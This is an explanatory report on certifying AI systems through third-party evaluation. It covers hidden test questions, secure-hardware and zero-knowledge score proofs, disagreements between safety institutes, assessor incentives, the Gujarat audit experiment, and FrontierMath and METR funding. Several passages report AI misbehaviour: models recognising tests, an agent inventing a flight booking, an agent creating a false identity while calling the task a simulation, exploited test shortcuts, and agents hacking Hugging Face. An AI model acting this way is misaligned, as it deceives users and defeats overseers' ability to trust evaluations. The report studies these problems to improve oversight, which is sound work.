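Few safety tests have this property. If MLCommons published its official prompts, a developer could train a chatbot to refuse exactly those requests, raising its grade without making it much safer. Taylor answers a related objection, that publishing tests shows adversaries what to evade, by pointing out that the algorithms protecting federal computer systems are public. But those systems depend on secret keys, which their users can change. Test questions are more like the keys than the algorithms, so the comparison supports publishing the method and hiding the questions,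 as Truong and colleagues propose.

Existing arrangements give each side some support. MLPerf shows that a fully published test can work if it measures speed and an auditor can inspect the software. ARC Prize shows that hidden tasks gradually lose their secrecy through use, so a certifier has to keep replacing them. Publishing the retired tasks would let outsiders examine the quality of past tests without helping developers prepare for the next. However, none of these cases is a controlled comparison, and Truong and colleagues offer no experiment showing that hybrid benchmarks predict performance in use better than public or private ones.

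### Proving a score without revealing the test

All of these arrangements require outsiders to trust whoever ran the test. Secure hardware could reduce that need, for example if the developer of the lease reader will not hand over its model and the laboratory will not reveal its 1,670 questions.

1. The developer and the laboratory agree on a program that loads the model, asks the questions, marks the answers and outputs only the score. Both read the code to make sure it leaks nothing else.
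2. The developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, and the laboratory publishes one of the questions and answer key. Any change to a file would change its fingerprint, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it.
3. They start the program in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose memory even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The processor takes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
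4. Both sides check the signature to confirm that the agreed program is running. Each then encrypts its secret file so that only this program can open it.
5. The program checks both files against the published fingerprints and runs the test. The processor signs a record containing the score and all three fingerprints.
6. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype based on such hardware and uses it to test Llama 3.1. The method still requires trust in the processor and its manufacturer. It also requires trust in whoever houses the machine, because someone with physical access might be able to extract the signing key and forge a result.

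A zero-knowledge proof lets the laboratory rely on mathematics instead of trusting the hardware. The developer publishes the model's fingerprint before the laboratory sends the questions. The developer then runs the model and computes a proof that the model with that fingerprint produced the answers. The laboratory can check this proof without seeing the model. A further proof could show the public that the answers earned the stated score, without revealing the questions or the answer key.

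In this simple version, the developer sees the questions. It had already fixed the tested model, so it cannot have trained that model on them. But it could train its next model on them, so the laboratory would need new questions each time. Other cryptographic methods can also hide the questions from the developer, but they require much more computation.

Even the simpler proofs are slow to produce. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang report that their prototype took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof was small, at less than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes per question, the lease test would take about 17 days on one comparable machine. Several machines could share the work, but the leading models are much larger, and an AI agent may run its model hundreds of times to finish a single task.

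Both methods could show that a given model got a given score on a given test, but the test might still be a bad one. If the answer key is wrong, running the test inside a secure processor won't correct the score. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* analysed 26 popular benchmarks and found that each had a significant risk of misleading users in at least one respect, such as correctness or how long the results stay useful. Experts would still have to review the questions and compare the scores with performance at work.

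A signed score also does not show that customers are using the tested model. Customers who download the lease reader can compare its fingerprint with the one on the record, but those who use it over the internet cannot unless the provider also runs its service on secure hardware and signs the answers. Even then, the record has to cover the whole product. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in a test of long tasks, Claude Fable 5 sometimes handed over to Claude Opus 4.8 midway, and the switch appeared only in a separate log entry. A fingerprint of Fable 5 alone would not have identified the system that finished those tasks.

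## Do independent testers get the same result?

If one laboratory scored the lease reader at 92% and another at 86%, whether it got a certificate would depend on where the developer sent it. Other fields look for such disagreements with proficiency tests. An organiser prepares a uniform batch of samples, such as bottles of water with a known amount of lead, and sends one to each laboratory. The laboratories measure without conferring, and each receives a score

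z = (x − X) / σ,

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value and σ is the spread that the organiser considers tolerable. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, while 3 or more in either direction means that something is wrong. If the accepted value is 10 micrograms per litre and σ is 0.5, a laboratory that reports 11.2 has a z of 2.4, which counts as a warning.

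Uniform samples are easier to provide in AI, because copies of a downloadable model are identical. The accepted value is harder to establish, because nobody can add a known amount of reading ability to a model. AI testers can only compare their results with each other. The nearest equivalents to a proficiency test are a few joint exercises by government institutes, which formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024 and have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

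### Three institutes, one model

In late 2024 the US, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, a downloadable model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) chose familiar public benchmarks because it wanted to study the testing more than the model. On GSM8K, a school arithmetic test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it write out its reasoning. Singapore's first result was 89.9%, the UK's was 94.8% and the US's was 96.4%, so with a pass mark of 95%, only the US institute would have certified the model.

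The institutes then shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how their software picked out the final answer and to limits on how much working the model could write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. A certifier normally works alone, so the original gap of 6.5 points is a better guide than the corrected score to what a buyer would face.

The results also differed on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. On a scale that combines precision and completeness, the model scored 73.3 in the UK, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the US. The American institute had told the model to reason step by step and had refined its instructions, while the other two kept theirs basic. More careful programming would have closed most of the GSM8K gap, but closing the SQuAD2.0 gap would require a decision about how much help to give the model. In a certification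 scheme, the scheme owner would make that decision.

For its next exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested two models in ten languages. It agreed on the cybersecurity prompts beforehand, which saved time later, but marking was still a problem. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes discrepancies between human reviewers and automated graders in several languages, including Telugu and Farsi. Even with detailed guides, reviewers working in the same language found that different interpretations were possible.

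### Agents make marking harder

In July 2025 the network published results from an exercise on AI agents (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). Seah, Zheng and colleagues give the full account in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026). The institutes mostly divided the work instead of repeating it, so the exercise can't show whether two of them would have reached the same score, but it does show several reasons they might not have.

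One part of the exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Two language models and human markers rated the agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a shorter account from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that one model disagreed with the human markers about 23% of the time on average, and the other about 28%. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the judging models classified the request as harmless. But the human markers also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

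The other part covered cybersecurity puzzles, on which two models made ten attempts each. The test environment caused some problems. One puzzle's instructions were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues blame this mismatch for four failures in one model's ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of faults like missing files or broken connections in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. A more capable model might have worked around these faults, so the laboratory was not to blame for every such failure.

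### The same twelve tasks in Singapore and Korea

The closest thing to a proper comparison of agent tests came in June 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Singaporean and Korean institutes tested three unnamed models on 12 office and customer-service tasks, such as handling a refund or booking a flight. The agent had to finish each task without revealing confidential information. The institutes shared the tasks, the marking criteria and the language model that did the marking, but each built its own test software and ran every model ten times on each task.

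The table gives the share of attempts that met every criterion for both correctness and safety.

| Tasks developed by | Model | Singapore's result | Korea's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two results are within five points of each other. These gaps shrink further if the 17 attempts that Singapore excluded for hitting its step limit are counted as failures. In the sixth pair, Model B's results on the Singaporean tasks are 23 points apart. If the attempts were independent, chance would produce a gap that wide in about 1% of comparisons, and in at least one of six comparisons about 6% of the time. The software therefore probably made a difference, but one unusual result among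 six isn't enough to prove it.

The two institutes also disagreed in some ways that the overall shares don't show. On the Korean tasks, Singapore found that Model B met the most correctness criteria (93.5%), while Korea found that Model A did (90.2%, compared with 84.5% for Model B). A buyer looking for the most accurate model would therefore have chosen differently depending on which institute's results they used. Baek and colleagues conclude that results are difficult to reproduce with independently built software, even on the same tasks.

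Marking went much better than in the 2025 exercise. In a sample of attempts, human reviewers agreed with the automated judge on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's tests and 95.6% in Korea's. The institutes had split each task into narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email contained an API key (a password for software). Two certifiers who each wrote their own tasks and criteria would probably agree less often than these institutes did.

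### The network's guidance for evaluators

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul. The document is for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests. Besides the record-keeping and separate tuning questions already described, the network recommends roughly the following steps.

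1. State why the test is taking place and define the ability to be measured, including what the definition leaves out.
2. Survey the available benchmarks and read their questions by hand where possible. Check their difficulty and the risk of contamination, and look for a human or AI baseline that shows whether a score of 10% is good or bad.
3. Mark every model by the same criteria. Prompts may differ between models if the aim is to find each one's best performance.
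4. Explore with two to five questions before tuning on a larger set. Record which settings were tried and rejected, and why.
5. Run each question several times, and check any AI grader against human marks on a representative sample.
6. Number the versions of the test code, start with small runs, and keep complete logs from both the model and the grader.
7. Read transcripts to find cheating, refusals and formatting errors, and report the uncertainty of the result.

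These steps would have caught many of the faults in the network's own exercises, including the misread answers and the misnamed file. Another recommendation is that evaluators check whether a provider is running a faulty copy of the model by comparing early results with the developer's published scores or other evaluations and investigating large discrepancies. This is sensible but riskier, because a tester who looks for mistakes only when a result differs from the developer's will miss mistakes that happen to produce a matching result. Independent scores could then drift towards the developer's without anyone intending it. A proficiency test avoids this by withholding the accepted value from the laboratories until they have reported their results.

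The guidance excludes tests of agents and attacks on safeguards, which cover much of what regulators want to know. It also excludes the interpretation of results, so it sets no pass marks and does not address how far two laboratories' results may differ. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network will turn to agents next. In ISED's companion piece, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should disclose enough for others to repeat a test where feasible. It makes an exception for material that could help someone cause harm, so the most safety-critical results will often be the hardest to check.

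### How hard did the tester try?

Results also depend on elicitation, such as the instructions that changed the SQuAD2.0 scores. For agents, the budget of tokens (pieces of text the model reads and writes) can matter even more. In a cybersecurity test by the British institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the test did not measure the model's limit.

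Seah and colleagues found that doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, because the weaker models in that exercise often repeated the same failed plan. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect either. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's scores and hardly affected the other's, though the detailed analysis and the summary differ on which model was which. A laboratory therefore cannot assume that the settings it used for one model will suit the next.

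Decisions about which successes count can matter as much as the effort put into testing. The research organisation METR estimates the length of task an AI agent can complete at a given level of reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers disqualified successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut in the test. A regulator with a threshold of 8 hours would have reached opposite decisions depending on which estimate it used, though both came from the same attempts.

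### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell that they are being tested. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, gave GPT-5.5 questions in a setting where it could infer that high scores might lead developers to remove its abilities or block its release. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, so there was little sign that it was underperforming on purpose. But in 52% of these samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it was aware of being tested, compared with none in the control versions.

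Agents in the network's exercises sometimes acted on such suspicions. When a flight-booking site failed to open, one agent in the Singapore–Korea study reasoned that it was in a demonstration and made up the reservation. In the 2025 exercise, an agent complied with a request to create a false identity and apply for a US social security number, while describing the task as a simulation. The first agent looked less capable than it might have been in real use, and the second may have looked less safe, so recognizing a test can evidently distort a result in either direction.

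Relying on a certificate means assuming that the system will behave for customers as it did for the laboratory. If the model can distinguish testing from ordinary use, that assumption needs separate evidence. The problem is most serious for claims that a model cannot do something, because they are based on its failures in tests. A certifier should at least report how often the model showed signs of recognising the test, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

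### What evaluators get to see

Access varies between evaluations and, as Fathom points out, shapes the evaluator's whole method. With an ordinary customer account, a tester can measure how often a model succeeds but may be unable to tell whether a failure was a refusal. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to its models' reasoning traces since GPT-5. Without those traces, Apollo could have reported that GPT-5.5 answered correctly, but not that its reasoning often described the task as a possible test.

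Developers have reasons to limit access, since a leak could expose trade secrets or help someone misuse the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most advanced models, recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary". Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) also acknowledges that repeating a developer's test may require a nearly identical model version, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which are often difficult to provide. A second laboratory with less access than the first might therefore get a different result even if both did good work.

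Buck, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a related dilemma in a post about third-party risk assessment. If an assessor makes a best guess about a secretive developer, poor performers have a reason to stay secretive. If the assessor gives a bad score instead, the developer can dismiss it as uninformed. AI Lab Watch, a website that rated developers, gave Google a low security score because it had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff found the ratings less credible as a result. A certifier can avoid this dilemma more easily than a rater by refusing to issue a certificate until it has seen enough, but only if the developer needs the certificate.

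Buck also warns that making results comparable between companies can discourage them from sharing private information. METR deliberately made its Frontier Risk Report very hard to use for such comparisons. This is a reasonable tradeoff for learning about risks that nobody could otherwise study, but buyers want a certificate that makes comparison easy.

### Advice from both sides

OpenAI, whose own models are assessed by outsiders, published its playbook in May 2026. The playbook distinguishes three kinds of claim: that a model can do something when testers draw out its best performance, that its safeguards withstand an attack, and that it does better than another model. It recommends testing the first two with the strongest credible setup and comparing models under a shared setup. It says reports should state the budget, the tools and the checks for cheating, refusals, contamination, broken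 tasks and deliberate underperformance, and should call the result a lower bound if the model was still improving when the budget ran out.

Most of this advice would make certificates more informative, and some of it goes against OpenAI's interests, because stronger elicitation makes it harder to claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. But OpenAI also names its own Codex software as a possible shared setup for comparing coding agents, which is more convenient for the company. Codex is open source, but it may suit OpenAI's models better than competitors' models.

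The Frontier Model Forum also represents the companies under assessment. It distinguishes three jobs for outsiders. They can confirm a developer's claims by repeating its tests or reviewing its methods and reasoning. They can test the same claims with their own methods, which the Forum calls robustness. Or they can add expertise or labor to the developer's team. A certificate would need at least one of the first two. An expert who helps a developer design its internal tests may do valuable work, but has not independently checked the result.

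Laboratories that try to confirm a result by repeating the developer's test can agree perfectly and still miss whatever that test misses. Checking robustness involves different tests, and laboratories may then disagree because the tests measure different things. The Forum observes that the lack of technical standards already makes assessors' results difficult to compare.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that carry out assessments, including METR, wrote AEF-1 as a minimum standard for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. It focuses on the conditions under which evaluators work, whereas OpenAI focuses on how they should test. Evaluators have interests too, because wider access and firmer guarantees of independence would make their work easier and more valuable. But the minimal access that developers prefer would let them decide what their assessors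 need to know. A certification scheme could settle this by fixing the access required for each type of claim before any developer applies.

### Can these methods support a pass or a fail?

The guard band around a pass mark normally allows for the error from using a limited number of questions. It should also allow for differences between laboratories, which do not shrink when a laboratory asks more questions. The three institutes' corrected GSM8K results had a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points. If laboratories testing the lease reader varied as much, a score of 92% on 1,670 questions would no longer be enough for a 90% pass mark, because the lower end of the 95% interval would fall just below 90%. With the uncorrected standard deviation of 3.4 points, the system would need almost 97%. Three results are too few to estimate the variation between laboratories well, but they show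 that it can be larger than the error from a limited number of questions.

Current methods can therefore support certifying a narrow ability that software can score reliably, provided that the laboratories use the same setup and the system scores well above the pass mark. The lease reader might qualify. For agents, the Singapore–Korea comparison supports publishing a measured rate with the test conditions, but a pass mark of 50% would have approved Model B in one country and rejected it in the other. A certificate that a system cannot do something has the weakest support, because two laboratories might agree only because neither tried hard enough to elicit the ability.

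Requiring two laboratories to test every system would be expensive. The Frontier Model Forum suggests repeating tests mainly for results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, and a certifier could do the same. The second laboratory would have to work without seeing the first one's score, or it might stop looking for errors once its own score matched.

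## Who pays the assessor: economic models, a field experiment and AI cases

The developer of the lease reader would normally choose and pay the laboratory that tests it. A laboratory that fails the system may lose a client. If it passes a bad system, most of the damage falls on the property firm, which had no say in choosing the laboratory. Economists have studied this conflict of interest in other markets, mainly with theoretical models. In India, researchers also ran a field experiment that changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories.

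### Why a certifier might reveal very little

George Akerlof described the underlying problem in 1970, using the market for used cars. Sellers know how good their cars are, but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price based on average quality. Owners of good cars find this price too low and keep their cars, which lowers the average quality and then the price. Albano and Lizzeri (1997) point out in *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries* that markets with uninformed buyers can be very inefficient when quality is costly to produce. A certifier could help by telling buyers the truth about quality, but it may make more money by not telling them everything.

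Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that under certain conditions a certifier without competitors earns the most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimal standard. To see why, suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, sellers know their own product's quality, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. The certifier announces a fee and a disclosure rule, then accurately tests the product of every seller who pays.

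Suppose the certifier reveals nothing except that the seller paid. If every seller pays, buyers expect a certified product to be average, so they offer 1/2. If they also assume that an uncertified product is worthless, a seller gets 1/2 with a certificate and nothing without one, so will pay any fee up to 1/2. The certifier can therefore take everything the sellers earn without telling buyers anything about quality.

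If the certifier reveals exact quality and charges a fee F, only sellers above some cut-off c will pay. Buyers will offer c/2 for uncertified products, which is their average quality. A seller exactly at the cut-off earns the same with or without certification, so c − F = c/2, which gives c = 2F. The share of sellers who pay is therefore 1 − 2F, and the certifier's income is F(1 − 2F), which is highest when F is 1/4. The better half of sellers then pay 1/4 each, and the certifier earns 1/8, a quarter of what it could earn by revealing nothing.

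A pass mark s falls between these cases. Certified products are worth (1 + s)/2 on average and uncertified ones s/2. The difference is always 1/2, so the certifier can charge 1/2 whatever the pass mark, but fewer sellers qualify as the pass mark rises.

| What the certifier reveals | Highest-earning fee | Share of sellers who pay | Certifier's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | All | 1/2 |
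| Whether quality is at least 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Whether quality is at least 0.9 | 1/2 | 1/10 | 1/20 |
| Exact quality | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |

In this example, the certifier tests accurately and keeps its promises, but it earns ten times as much by certifying everyone as it would by setting a pass mark of 0.9.

The result depends heavily on what buyers believe about uncertified products. As long as every seller has a certificate, buyers never see an uncertified product that could prove them wrong. If they thought such a product was average, the empty certificate would be worth nothing. The example also assumes that no product is harmful. If some did more harm than good, the certifier would earn most by setting a minimal standard that excluded those and certifying all the rest.

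Another assumption is that sellers can't change the quality of their products. A certificate that reveals nothing gives them no reason to improve, so if buyers will pay more for better products, a certifier may earn more by revealing something. *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (2001) studies sellers who can choose their quality and finds that a certifier increases their incentive to produce good products, but that quality stays lower than it would be if buyers were fully informed.

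Real certifiers often reveal little. According to *Coarse Grades*, certifiers that issue pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep exact test results confidential. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, whereas the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use and expected cost. This pattern fits Lizzeri's result but does not prove that profit is the reason, since simple labels are also easier to read. For AI, a scheme owner could require the certifier to publish the measured success rate and its uncertainty along with the pass.

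Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. If a second certifier offered to reveal exact quality for a small fee, the seller of a nearly perfect product would switch, because that seller keeps nothing after paying the first certifier. Buyers would then expect less from the first certifier's remaining clients, so the next-best sellers would leave too.

### Shopping for the best result

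Competition can have the opposite effect if sellers can hide bad results. A lease reader with a true success rate of 88% has about a 23% chance of passing a 200-question test with a plain 90% pass mark. If its developer tries five laboratories that use different questions, the chance of at least one pass is about 72%. The developer could then show the property firm only the pass, even if all five laboratories were honest.

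Laboratories may also become more lenient to attract customers. Economists, including Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro in 2012, have modelled this problem for credit ratings, where the company that issues a bond usually pays the agency that rates it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that suggest it happens in practice. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers pay and one that investors pay. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side.

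These comparisons can't fully separate the effect of payment from other differences between companies or teams, but an experiment that randomly assigns payment rules can.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, introduced private environmental audits because government inspections seemed to be failing. Factories with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year and reported to the state regulator. Factories in the study reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had not taken.

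Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half to a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
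3. Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. From the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare both groups of auditors with independent measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the checks found that only 41% did. Auditors put 73% of their readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of the independent readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

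The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants where it worked under the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest people. Some misreporting remained, since auditors in the new system placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, while the checks found only 14% there.

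Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a survey about six months after the last audits. J-PAL, a research centre with which the researchers are affiliated, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so even accurate reports gave plants slightly over the limit little reason to spend money on getting below it.

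Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee without doing the work. If auditors weren't randomly assigned, they could still attract customers by being known as lenient. Random assignment alone would not help if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements.

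They also estimate that the changes cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, but they call these numbers tentative.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that how assessors are chosen and paid can distort what they report. It doesn't show that AI assessors behave like Gujarat's auditors, many of whom seem to have invented their readings. If assessors already work carefully, changing who pays them will improve their results less.

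Re-checking is also harder for AI. Gujarat's colleges measured the same pollutants as the auditors, in the same places and with the same procedures. AI laboratories can disagree even when none of them has an interest in the result, as the three government institutes did on school arithmetic. A bonus for agreeing with the re-check could therefore penalise a laboratory for getting better performance out of a model than the re-checker does. A certifier could reduce this problem by fixing the test setup and comparing results over many systems. Differences that don't come from bias would then partly cancel out, while a consistent bias towards clients would remain visible.

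Random assignment also requires enough qualified assessors. The experiment in Gujarat involved 42 audit firms in its first year. Far fewer organisations can test the most advanced AI models, and they differ in expertise, so a random draw could send a cybersecurity test to a laboratory that specialises in something else. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an assessor needs a long time to learn about a client.

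The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that the re-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors. The audits were also compulsory. If AI certification is voluntary, a developer that dislikes its assigned laboratory can go without a certificate.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for the core of FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming its sponsor. The following month, OpenAI presented its o3 model with a score of just over 25%, compared with less than 2% for earlier models such as GPT-4, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch disclosed the partnership at about the same time but did not yet say who owned the problems or could see them.

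Epoch AI published those terms later, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the problems and solutions except for a planned holdout set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly.

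Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the arrangement. In a discussion under the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the funding source and OpenAI's access to the data, and apologized for not negotiating harder. Epoch said in its statement that, under the contract, it could have told contributors that an unnamed AI company was sponsoring the work.

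There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's restraint. Epoch was still finalizing the main safeguard, a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. A set that small can reveal only large differences. If a model scored about 25% on it, the 95% interval would run from roughly 15% to 38%.

Epoch AI acknowledged in *What is Epoch* that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in the FrontierMath results for OpenAI's models. It promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks and to give AI companies equal access, for instance by publishing the tests or letting any company pay for access. Under those terms, a developer could still fund a test without gaining an advantage on it. A certifier would also have to disclose its funding before anyone relied on its results.

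### METR and $400,000 of credits

METR has gone further in avoiding developers' money. It is funded mainly by donations, has a small contract with the European AI Office, and has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it does accept large amounts of free access to their models. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, listed this access as a source of conflicting incentives in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*. At that time METR was also open to donations, within limits, from individual employees of AI companies, but its current policy excludes donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

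METR's arrangement with OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows how much an assessor can depend on a developer even without receiving a fee. After OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI let two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses the terms in unusual detail.

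| | Terms of the investigation |
|---|---|
| Money | No fee; free credits for OpenAI's models, of which METR used about $400,000 |
| Time | Six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions, one added at OpenAI's request; OpenAI set the dates covered |
| Access | About 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and conversations with nine researchers; no access to the main model involved |
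| Publication | METR could describe the scope and terms in general; OpenAI could remove any other non-public information |

The records were too long for people to read in the time available, so METR needed the credits to analyse them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents involved in the incident were running on that same model. METR found no specific case in which the model lied about the records but could not rule this out. If METR had bought the credits, it would still have relied on OpenAI's model to investigate OpenAI.

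OpenAI's power over publication was probably a greater threat to independence than the credits. METR says that OpenAI removed no information important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of its emphasis and tone in response. METR knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. It admits that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but stands by its substantive conclusions.

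OpenAI was also more open than the terms required. When METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied more records. This helped METR produce a fuller account, but also shows that METR depended on OpenAI's willingness to cooperate. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticized OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that US transport-accident investigators have.

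*California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) discusses the credits alongside SB 813, the bill on independent verification organizations that California's legislature passed a few days after METR published its report. METR was investigating an incident, not issuing a certificate, but a certifier testing an expensive model would also have to either pay for computing or accept it as a gift.

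### Comparing the payment rules

Several changes could weaken the link between an assessor's income and its conclusions. Each deals with a different part of the problem.

| Rule | What it prevents | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee, paid in advance | Paying extra for a pass | The laboratory's interest in being hired again |
| Pooled funding | One developer paying its own assessor | A shared interest among developers in easy tests |
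| Random assignment | Choosing a lenient laboratory | Refusing to take part, if certification is voluntary |
| Rotation | Very long relationships | Choosing a lenient successor |
| Public funding | Dependence on developers' money | Dependence on government budgets and developers' cooperation |

A flat fee is the easiest arrangement to introduce. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required payment in advance. But a flat fee can still give an assessor a financial reason to pass its clients. A laboratory might charge a developer $50,000 a year, pass or fail. If the developer would go elsewhere after failing, the laboratory risks losing $200,000 over the next four years.

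Rotating auditors looks weak on its own. Gujarat's old system barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and dishonest auditors risked losing their licences. But plants still chose their next auditor, so auditors still benefited from a reputation for leniency. Rotation may be more useful when someone other than the developer chooses the replacement.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose combining several of these rules. Leading developers would each pay perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund, or about $10 million to $50 million at the spending levels the paper cites. The fund, run by an independent nonprofit, would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period. The plan would also set qualifications for assessors and give them a protected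 way to report interference.

The fund would make it harder for a developer to punish an assessor for a bad result. However, Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to help start it, and all developers might prefer cheap tests and modest demands for access. Who appoints the nonprofit's board would therefore matter almost as much as who contributes the money. There is also no direct evidence from AI for the proposal, although the Gujarat experiment supports combining central payment with outside selection.

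Publicly funded assessors don't depend on developers' money, but public funding does not guarantee good assessments. Gujarat turned to private auditors because public inspections seemed ineffective. A government may also want a domestic company to succeed, or cut an assessor's budget after an unwelcome result.

A practical objection to any attempt to make assessors independent of developers is that only developers can afford the work. Buyers benefit from a certificate, but because everyone can read the result, each has a reason to let someone else pay for the test. Donors can support some assessors. AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research* reports that METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could have afforded $400,000 of credits. But Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and small to support a whole industry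 of assessors, and donors have little reason to pay for certifying an ordinary lease reader.

But the company that pays doesn't have to choose the assessor. J-PAL reports that Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015. Factories pay a fixed price for the audit, and software selects the auditor so that neither the factory nor the regulator can influence the choice. An AI scheme could charge developers the same way. It could ease the burden on small companies by basing a levy on AI spending, though even a small developer would need to pay enough to cover a proper test.

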